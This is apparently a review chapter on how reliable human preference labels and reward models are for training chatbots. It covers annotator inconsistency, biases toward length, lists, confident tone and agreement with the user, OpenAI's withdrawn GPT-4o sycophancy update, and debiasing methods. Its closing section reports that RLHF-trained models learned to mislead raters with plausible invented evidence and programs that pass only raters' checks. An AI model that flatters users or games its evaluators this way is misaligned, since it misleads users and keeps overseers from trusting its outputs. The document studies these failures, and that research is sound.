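Few studies directly test whether people repeat their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

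Someone who picks their usual favourite 80 percent of the time would agree with themselves 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), the rate observed here. Not every mismatch was a reversal, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 57 to 79 percent, and the results may also depend on which ten people came back.

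The study's participants agreed with their own earlier judgments about as often as different annotators agree with each other in other datasets. These two rates come from different comparisons. If they came from the same ones, their similarity would imply little lasting disagreement between people. The study can't measure how often its participants agree with each other, because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

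People can give stable judgments about pairs of long texts. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings were highly stable when they saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. But it may be easier to judge whether two texts are similar than which is better.

Wu tried a more indirect test. After choosing between two responses, participants saw their choice on a new page and were asked to justify it. On four trials per participant, the page instead showed the response they had rejected. Participants detected only 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and many defended the answer they had turned down. The result supports the validate-first view on a narrow point, which is that a fluent written justification is poor evidence that a label records a real preference. It does not show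 that participants would choose differently next time, because the page showed one response with nothing to compare it to. Some participants who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

Annotators' wavering on close pairs may do more harm than its overall rate suggests. In a separate experiment, Wu reversed 30 percent of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing labels on the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the models' signal, while reversing those on the pairs with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Unsure annotators would reverse only some of the close pairs, so the damage in practice would be smaller than in the experiment.

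### Repeated and reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 percent) in PluriHarms.

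Both figures include differences that may have been justified. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical responses, so in the rest the annotator may have given a better answer a better score. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9 percent for a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, but some of those differences may also have been justified. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involved prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered unequal, such as two requests about animal cruelty, one more graphic than the other. A 15-point gap between the ratings of such prompts could be correct.

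A stricter search of PRISM left 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The two scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into their four response types:

| Response type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no real opinion | 25 (57%) | A routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
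| Constructed preference: the annotator forms an opinion from whatever comes to mind | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the annotator misreads the task or is not paying attention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference: the annotator has a real opinion, here one that has not settled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

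All 44 cases entered the sample because they were inconsistent, so the percentages do not show how common each type is among labels in general. The classification also relies heavily on what the conversation was about. The researchers classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about them. The annotator who gave a polite greeting 10 out of 100 might equally have misunderstood the scale. The search also did not require the earlier conversation to match, and the same reply can be apt in one conversation and unhelpful in another.

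The test of wording used seven pairs of prompts from PluriHarms, three of which the researchers judged equivalent. Annotators' ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other 70.8 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 percent of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. On the four unequal pairs, 7.9 percent of responses rated the milder prompt more harmful by over 15 points.

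Three equivalent pairs are too few to say how sensitive annotators are in general, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Annotators rated one version of the reactor request 15 points higher on average than the other, so they may have noticed a real difference. Ratings were most stable for the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but hardly anyone found either version harmful, which left little room for the ratings to differ.

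PRISM and PluriHarms also record scores, while most reward models learn from choices between replies. A rater who is generous on Monday and strict on Friday will give the same reply different scores but may still choose the same reply from a pair on both days. The figures could therefore overstate how unstable preference labels are.

### Are consistent annotators stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared annotators across 36 themes in PluriHarms, such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the ratings by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings, and treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency. The more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average, and the ratio correlated at −0.65 with an annotator's average rating. They conclude that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive.

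Part of the gap could arise because ratings near the top of a scale have little room to vary. An annotator who gives at least 95 to every prompt about self-harm will look consistent on that theme however much the prompts differ. Dividing by the annotator's own variance corrects for annotators who use a narrow range on every subject, but not for those who rate near the maximum only on dangerous ones.

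The ratio is also weak because it compares ratings of different prompts. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who gives 20 to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and 90 to a request for methods is making a sensible distinction, but the ratio counts the spread as inconsistency. In a statistical model of the ratio, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance that personal traits did not explain, and differences between annotators for about 11 percent. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves conclude that inconsistency is not a stable personal trait, which weakens the case for improving labels by removing annotators.

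In a simulation, filtering out the less consistent half of annotators changed the majority verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, or about 11 percent, compared with drawing from all annotators. The simulation repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11 prompts. The paper's claim that filtering reverses the verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts appears to add the two counts together.

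Even this smaller figure comes from conditions that make reversals more likely. The filter removes half of the annotators, and nearly two thirds of the prompts were meant to be moderately harmful, where a small shift in ratings can reverse a verdict. A fair comparison would remove half of the annotators at random and count how many verdicts change. The simulation shows that the choice of annotators can decide borderline cases, but not that the consistent annotators were right.

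### Consistently measuring the wrong thing

Suppose a developer wants "helpful" to mean that an answer solves the user's problem, but an annotator takes it to mean that the answer is comforting. She sees two replies to someone with chest pain and prefers the reassuring one to the one that advises calling an ambulance. She makes the same choice when she is asked again a week later, when the replies appear in the opposite order, and when the question asks which reply "assists the user effectively". She also prefers the more comforting reply in other medical conversations.

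This annotator passes all four consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, which cover repetition, wording, order and related items. Her labels are perfectly reliable, but they measure comfort. If half of the annotators read the instruction her way, repeated labeling would show a large, lasting disagreement that looks like a difference in values, whereas it would show no disagreement if all of them did.

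### Separating values from error

Zhang and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for the pluralist view. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. The researchers read 50 of the diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Differences over length were a likely cause in 38 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and ambiguous prompts were one in about a fifth. Factual errors and other outright failures in a response were a likely cause in only 14 and 24 percent, respectively.

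These causes are the researchers' interpretations, because annotators did not explain their choices or judge the same pair twice. Some annotators who disagreed about length may have had no real preference. The most convincing cases of real disagreement are the 11 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2 for which annotators had strong but opposite preferences. In the three-day repeat, strong preferences were more stable than weak ones.

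Li and colleagues also read disagreement as pluralism, using the same ratings in which Ghafouri and colleagues found instability. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits had a small influence on harm ratings. They explained 2.3 percent of the variance, or 6.9 percent when the researchers allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27.3 percent. Tailoring safety models to individuals improved their predictions of people's ratings, which favours the pluralist reading. But some of that improvement could come from learning who rates everything harshly, and such harshness cancels out when an annotator compares two responses.

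*Labels have Human Values* (2026) groups annotations by the values they appear to reflect and measures how much disagreement remains within each group. On two datasets about duties and rights, one way of grouping removed nearly all of the disagreement within groups. This supports the pluralists if the groups reflect values that people hold independently of these labels. But splitting annotators into smaller groups tends to reduce the measured disagreement even when the groups are arbitrary, so the result needs to be compared with results from random groups of the same size.

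Other researchers try to model annotators' values and errors together. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates a separate correct answer for each group of annotators, such as people with similar backgrounds, and gives less weight to individuals who make mistakes. The method would still treat a mistake shared by a whole group as that group's point of view.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling errors much as generalizability theory divides job ratings. Their framework separates four sources: an annotator's consistent errors, occasional slips, the difficulty of the item, and differences in how annotators interpret it. For example, someone without medical knowledge may misjudge a claim about vitamin D every time, while someone who knows the planets may misjudge a claim about Venus once because they are tired. The framework also includes a test of whether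 a task behaves as if it has one right answer for everyone or a different one for each annotator. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all four sources in a dataset where annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. That supports the noise modellers' claim that statistics can separate the sources of disagreement, and the validate-first claim that those sources need different remedies. These sources may contribute in different proportions when annotators choose between chatbot answers.

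People can also agree about an answer's qualities and still disagree about how much each one matters. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied this in reviews for a machine learning conference, where reviewers score a paper's contribution, soundness and presentation before giving an overall score. They estimated how reviewers as a group combine the three scores into an overall score, then measured how far each reviewer departed from that pattern. In a simplified model of the conference, removing these departures would change nearly 16 percent of decisions. Kitch and Shah treat the departures as a bias to correct, because they think the decision on a paper should not depend on which reviewer it gets. A pluralist could instead see them as differences in values, and some may be random or reflect a merit that the form did not ask about.

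## What preference labels reward besides quality

An annotator can choose consistently and still reward something other than quality. Most research on such biases concerns length, formatting, a confident tone, and agreement with the user. A newer hypothesis is that labels also reflect the annotator's state of mind. A reward model can amplify a weak bias in the labels, and some of the worst biases seem to arise in the reward model itself.

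### When a feature is contamination

A longer answer is sometimes better, so a preference for length is not necessarily a fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if a response's true quality does not depend on it once the other features are fixed. They point out that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are spurious, so someone first has to define quality.

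Whether length or warmth makes a response better depends on the product. A worked example that triples the length of an answer is padding for a driver listening to a spoken reply, but it may be the most useful part for a student. Warmth helps a recently bereaved person but gets in the way of a code review. Gehrmann likewise argues that the right judgement about refusals and toxic language depends on the application and the policies that govern it.

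Annotators can also give too much weight to a legitimate feature. Suppose formatting an answer as a list helps, so that well-informed users would choose the list 60 percent of the time. If annotators choose it 65.5 percent of the time, the reward model learns a score gap of 0.64 instead of the correct 0.41. A little over a third of the gap is error, so a developer who removed the whole gap would make the reward model worse.

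The leading studies of these biases use different standards. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models with the majority preference of human raters, while *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) mostly compares them with the correct answer. A reward model that favors flattery exactly as much as human raters do would meet the first standard but could fall far short of the second.

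### Length and formatting

Early studies, including Singhal and colleagues' *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward models gave longer answers higher scores and that policies trained on those scores became wordier. These correlations do not show that length itself raised the scores, because longer answers often contain more information.

Bharadwaj and colleagues built matched pairs of answers to isolate the effect of features such as length. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions in a pair were the model's rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The models in the study, which included four reward models, favoured the padded version 60.1 percent of the time and the version laid out as a list 89.5 percent of the time.

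Reward models' preference for lists seems to come from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, the answer with the list was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. The raters who judged the matched pairs chose lists about as often as the reward models did.

In training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, that answer won just 54.4 percent of the time. Yet the reward models favoured jargon far more than the raters did, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on more than half of the matched pairs. Across all five features in the study, the average correlation between the exaggerated feature and the choice of answer was −0.12 for the raters and 0.36 for a reward model. The reward models apparently turned a slight tendency in the labels into a strong preference. The comparison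 between labels and reward models is only approximate, because these raters did not label the training data and some of that data is synthetic.

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard benchmark. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they took a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. An older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often, so padding could make them choose the wrong answer over the correct one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference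 for length, and had evidently overcorrected.

One of these newer models still showed a correlation of 0.27 between reward and length across the benchmark's varied responses. Both results can be true if the longer responses in the benchmark tend to be better. A developer who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the model rewarded answers for being long, and might correct it in the wrong direction.

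Researchers usually measure formatting with simple counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for instance, counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that produce bold text. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite *From Lists to Emojis* as evidence that training easily amplifies formatting preferences in the policy.

### Confident tone

In 2023 Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo reported that an assertive tone made annotators notice fewer factual errors. This resembles the halo effect in job ratings. An annotator asked to rate accuracy may judge by fluency instead, especially if checking the facts would take ten minutes and the fluency is obvious at once. Giving annotators time and sources should reduce the bias if the halo effect is the weak form, in which the impression only fills gaps in what they know, but would do less against the strong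 form.

Fein and colleagues measured the corresponding bias in reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. By their standard, a reward model should score a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, and both above any wrong answer. It should score a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one, because the reader at least has some warning.

All five reward models gave higher scores to wrong answers without the warning. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent. The researchers tested only the reward models, so this experiment does not show how much of the bias came from human labels.

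The bias does not always grow in the policy either. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against one of these reward models, and the Llama model's stated confidence did not change. It rose only when they added a length penalty.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data in 2023. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, annotators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

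Flattery alone may have little appeal to human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy", and exaggerated the praise and agreement in one of two answers. Raters chose the more flattering answer only about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than the raters did, but AI judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time. Replacing human raters with AI judges could therefore increase the bias toward flattery.

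Fein and colleagues tested agreement on questions with a correct answer. They kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no view, then added the user's own suggestion to the prompt:

| Reward model | Favoured the user's answer when it was wrong | Favoured the user's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
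| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally, the middle column would be 0 percent and the last column 100 percent. The older model's scores are odd, because a correct suggestion should not make it change an answer that was already right. Adding any opinion to the prompt seems to disturb its scores, so not all of its 63 percent is deference. AllenAI-Llama-8B shows deference more clearly, since it nearly always agreed with users who were right and usually agreed with those who were wrong.

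Three of these models were trained with the same procedure but started from different language models, and they side with a mistaken user at rates from 24 to 43 percent, so labels are evidently not the only source of the bias. It can also grow in training. Shapira and colleagues, for example, found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than before.

Labels may favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it, whereas an independent annotator may not share the mistake. If this conjecture is right, developers could reduce the bias by having different people write prompts and label responses. When chatbot companies train on ratings from their own users, the same person does both.

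### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model had become sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In *expanding on sycophancy*, a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company considered this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together tipped the model towards sycophancy. The company said it believed the changes "weakened the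 influence of our primary reward signal", which had helped to keep sycophancy in check (quoted in Willison, 2025, *2nd May 2025*).

The company's automated evaluations missed the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), the company told its human testers to concentrate on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it anyway because it did well in A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version.

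Those A/B tests were a weak check on flattery because OpenAI measures their results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the test. The same problem arises in personnel psychology when a supervisor sees an employee's test score before giving the rating that will be used to validate the test.

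Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that the rollback took 24 hours. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, offer more control over the chatbot's personality, and treat behaviour problems more like safety risks when testing new models. These accounts are good evidence that a model can receive favourable user feedback despite having a fault that users resent. They cannot show how much of the fault came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

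### Measuring many features at once

Matched pairs test one feature at a time. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimate the effects of many features together by regression. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs, and had GPT-4 Turbo mark whether each response had each of 19 features. Two were target features that the labels were supposed to reward, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted this equation to the reward model's scores:

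reward = prompt effect + sum of (coefficient × feature) + error

Each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 otherwise. The prompt effect absorbs whatever the two responses to a prompt have in common, so the coefficients depend on how the responses differ. If they differ only in harmlessness, the difference in their scores helps estimate the coefficient for harmlessness.

Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a small public reward model, one trained with HH-RLHF and an earlier one trained without it:

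| | Trained without HH-RLHF | Trained with HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Points for harmlessness | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Points for eloquence | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Agreement with the human label | 57% | 74% |

Training on these labels increased the reward for a target feature and reduced the reward for eloquence. The bias towards eloquence therefore existed before the new labels, which weakened it but did not eliminate it. When the researchers rewrote responses in a more positive tone, the reward model's preferences matched the labels less often, which suggests that sentiment could still affect its scores.

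After training, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26 percent of pairs. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance. In 8 percent of pairs, the model agreed with annotators before training but not after. Some of the model's rankings may be better than the labels they contradict, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label in only 34 percent of the pairs where the model disagreed with it both before and after training. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the resistance to noise in the dataset.

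The regression depends on the quality of the feature labels. One language model judged all 19 features, and its labels may also show a halo effect. If it tends to label eloquent answers as helpful, some of the reward for eloquence will appear as reward for helpfulness. The regression also cannot estimate a coefficient for a spoiler missing from the list.

### The annotator's state and working conditions

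Two annotators may see the same pair of responses under very different conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term *rater state shift* for a lasting change in an annotator's mood, attention or self-control during the work. The shift becomes a *rater state confound* when the label reflects that state instead of a stable judgement of the responses.

The suspected shift towards responses that offer emotional validation could occur because workers are still strained from labelling harmful content when they compare chatbot answers, or because the conversations they compare are themselves distressing.

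This is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in labels, in a reward model or in a policy. The paper makes five testable predictions and sets thresholds for how large an effect an initial audit should find. Some of the tests need data that only developers hold. The audit would examine how soon validation appears in a response, how strong it is and how much of the response it takes up. Ordinary sentiment scores are too crude for this because they can count both a therapist's measured reply and a gushing reply as positive.

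An audit of finished models could find the pattern but not its cause, since ordinary sycophancy might produce similar replies. A developer could test the cause more directly by randomly assigning annotators to label either distressing or neutral material, then asking both groups to compare the same pairs of supportive replies. If the two groups made similar choices, the hypothesis would be much less plausible.

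There is better evidence that task design can bias labels. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked carbon dioxide figures that they believed an AI system had extracted from company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error. They accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. Bonus payments for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked automation.

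Checking a figure differs from choosing between two answers, so the size of these effects may not carry over, but the incentive probably does. If an annotation form asks for a written explanation only when someone picks "both are bad", all annotators have the same reason to pick something else. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when they all start from the same AI suggestions.

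### Removing contaminants

The simplest remedy is to train the reward model not to reward a feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o exaggerate a feature in the losing responses from existing training pairs, then retrained the reward models on new pairs in which the exaggerated response always lost. Average disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell most for vagueness and jargon, by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points, and by only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery, because the original reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

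Matched pairs also depend on the rewrite changing one thing without changing others. An earlier method, CLAIR, made minimal edits to a response for this purpose, but the intended and actual differences overlapped by only 43 percent.

Fein and colleagues reduced biases in reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts each response into a long list of numbers before it computes a score. They averaged these lists over padded answers and over concise ones, and used the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. They then subtracted the part of each response's list that lay along that direction. This reduced the length bias in their mathematics test, and a similar correction reduced the penalty for hedging. With the length correction, average benchmark accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

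The method did not work well on sycophancy. Corrections that made a reward model favor agreement less often when users were wrong also made it favor agreement less often when users were right, or had other drawbacks. The researchers also found a bias that they did not expect a simple correction to remove. Reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

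A correction that looks successful in the reward model can fail in the policy. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted points for every token (a word or part of a word) while training a Llama model:

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
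| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, because removing one route to a high score pushes the policy toward others. Hedging makes answers longer and reward models score it lower, so the penalty and the reward model both discourage it. The rise in confidence is small, however, and some of the lost accuracy may come from shorter answers leaving less room for reasoning. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

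Length is also linked to agreement. In another test, eight language models responded to people's accounts of disputes in which other readers had judged the writer to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy in personal advice, although the trained Llama model showed no significant change in it.

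The choice of statistic can hide a correction's failure to remove length bias. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled responses to all prompts, one published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy is trained to produce high-reward answers to each prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more. By that measure, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

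Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Whether a correction succeeds depends on the policy the developer then trains, because policies already tend towards different flaws. The researchers recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward model and tracking confidence and sycophancy as well as length. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to confirm success by this standard. For five of the methods, quality fell in at least one setting.

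Another approach is to build cleaner preference data from the start. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, begin with a stated criterion such as "cite primary sources". Their method, CAPS, generates questions to which the criterion might apply and collects 20 responses to each. An AI judge scores every response twice, once for how well it meets the criterion and once for overall quality without seeing the criterion. CAPS keeps a question only if responses that meet the criterion also score moderately higher for overall quality. It then filters the pairs:

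attribution ratio = criterion gap ÷ the larger of the criterion gap and the overall gap

If the chosen response leads by 2 points on the criterion and 5 points overall, the ratio is 0.4. Something other than the criterion must account for much of the overall gap, and CAPS drops the pair because the ratio is below 0.6. If the response leads by 4 points on the criterion and 3 overall, the ratio is 1 and CAPS can keep the pair.

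An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 25.7 on a test of following instructions before training on either dataset. It scored 35.0 after training on 20,000 of these pairs and 32.3 after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference. On a creative writing test, the version trained on these pairs scored 74.5 and the version trained on human labels scored 59.0. Removing both filters reduced the instruction score to 28.7, so the filtering accounts for much of the gain.

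These results come from single training runs, and better performance is only indirect evidence of less contamination. The ratio can also miss contamination. If the chosen response leads by 4 points on the criterion and 4 points overall, it gets a ratio of 1 even if its overall lead came entirely from its length. One language model produced both scores, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may share biases, which could pass through the filter.

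*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the stated criterion into the reward. Its reward model scores responses on a rubric of desirable and undesirable behaviours, and preference labels determine how much each behaviour counts. In one version, a constraint prevents behaviours listed as undesirable from getting a positive weight. If annotators like flattery and the rubric lists it as undesirable, their labels can reduce the penalty to zero but cannot turn it into a bonus. Developers can also see and change the weight. A bias towards something the rubric omits is less likely to enter through the labels, but it could still enter through the model that applies the rubric.

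## What raters cannot see or are not asked

Job ratings and preference labels also leave out parts of quality, and this deficiency has similar causes in both. The rater may not be asked about a part, may be unable to observe it, or may give the rating before its effects appear.

### What job ratings leave out

A sales manager who spends one day a month on the road with each representative sees about a twentieth of their work, and probably sees them at their best. Rating forms can also leave out parts of performance. Many early forms covered assigned tasks but not cooperation, such as helping a colleague who has fallen behind, or harmful conduct, such as theft and bullying. Psychologists now count both as part of performance. Supervisors find harmful conduct especially hard to rate because employees hide it.

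The psychologist John Campbell developed the best-known theory of what a full rating would cover, partly from research on US Army jobs in the 1980s. He defined performance as what people do that is relevant to the organisation's goals, and excluded results such as sales because they also depend on luck and the market. He divided performance into eight components: tasks specific to the job, tasks common to many jobs, communication, effort, personal discipline, support for colleagues, supervision and administration. Not every job involves all eight. Campbell argued that no single score can represent overall performance, because someone can be good at one component and poor at another.

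Supervisors' ratings give this theory little support, since specific dimensions account for so little of the variance in the ratings. But the components could be quite distinct and still look alike in ratings if supervisors don't tell them apart.

Hands-on tests depend less on a supervisor's general impression and separate the parts of a job more clearly. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (National Research Council, 1991) reports that, for Marine Corps riflemen, a composite of aptitude tests correlated 0.51 with hands-on scores for land navigation but only 0.13 with those for live rifle fire. Navigation scores were more reliable, but the gap remains after correcting for this, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.19. A researcher who left shooting out of the criterion would overestimate how well the aptitude tests predict a rifleman's performance.

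Performance also changes over time. In 1960 Edwin Ghiselli and Mason Haire reported that, in taxi drivers' first 18 weeks at work, the tests that best predicted early takings differed from those that best predicted later takings. Psychologists call a standard that shifts like this a *dynamic criterion*. Gerald Barrett and colleagues objected in 1985 that such shifts were rarer than people supposed, and that unreliable measures could produce many of them. James Austin and colleagues replied in 1989 that workers' scores correlate less as the interval between measurements grows, so their ranking does change. Both sides may be right, because rankings can drift while a test keeps most of its validity. An employer who validates a test on three-month ratings but keeps people for ten years still has reason to check whether the test predicts later performance.

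### Three gaps in preference labels

Preference labels have gaps of the same kinds. An *unasked quality* is one that the instructions do not mention and annotators do not think to consider, such as whether a tutoring chatbot discourages students from working things out by always giving the full solution. An *unchecked quality* is one that annotators would reward if they had the time and knowledge to assess it, such as the security of a program or the accuracy of a legal citation. A *delayed effect* appears only after the annotator has chosen. For example, an annotator comparing two answers about lending money to a brother cannot know whether the brother will repay it.

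Developers can ask raters about a quality the questions left out, provide more time or expertise when raters did not check a quality, and wait for a delayed effect or try to simulate it. The harm from leaving a quality out of the ratings depends on how it relates to the rated qualities, as the best-of-16 example showed.

### Wrong answers that people approve

The best-known experiment on qualities that raters don't check is now several model generations old. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after training on human feedback. The experiment used two tasks with answer keys. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

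The 35 raters for the first task had three minutes for each answer, although the passages, about 5,000 tokens long, would take roughly 15 minutes to read. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from general preferences on a chatbot comparison site, and the other from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. No large set of human judgements existed for the programs, so they rewarded passing the benchmark's two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks raters tended to make.

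| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after training | Share of all judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In Wen and colleagues' study, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more often correct. Carelessness does not explain the change, because raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

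After training, the models' wrong answers had fewer of the flaws that people look for. Their arguments were no longer self-contradictory, and their invented evidence was more plausible. Their programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so raters relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3 percent, but only the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote.

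Later work casts doubt on how typical this result is. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. In a rerun of the original training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

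Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and they gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

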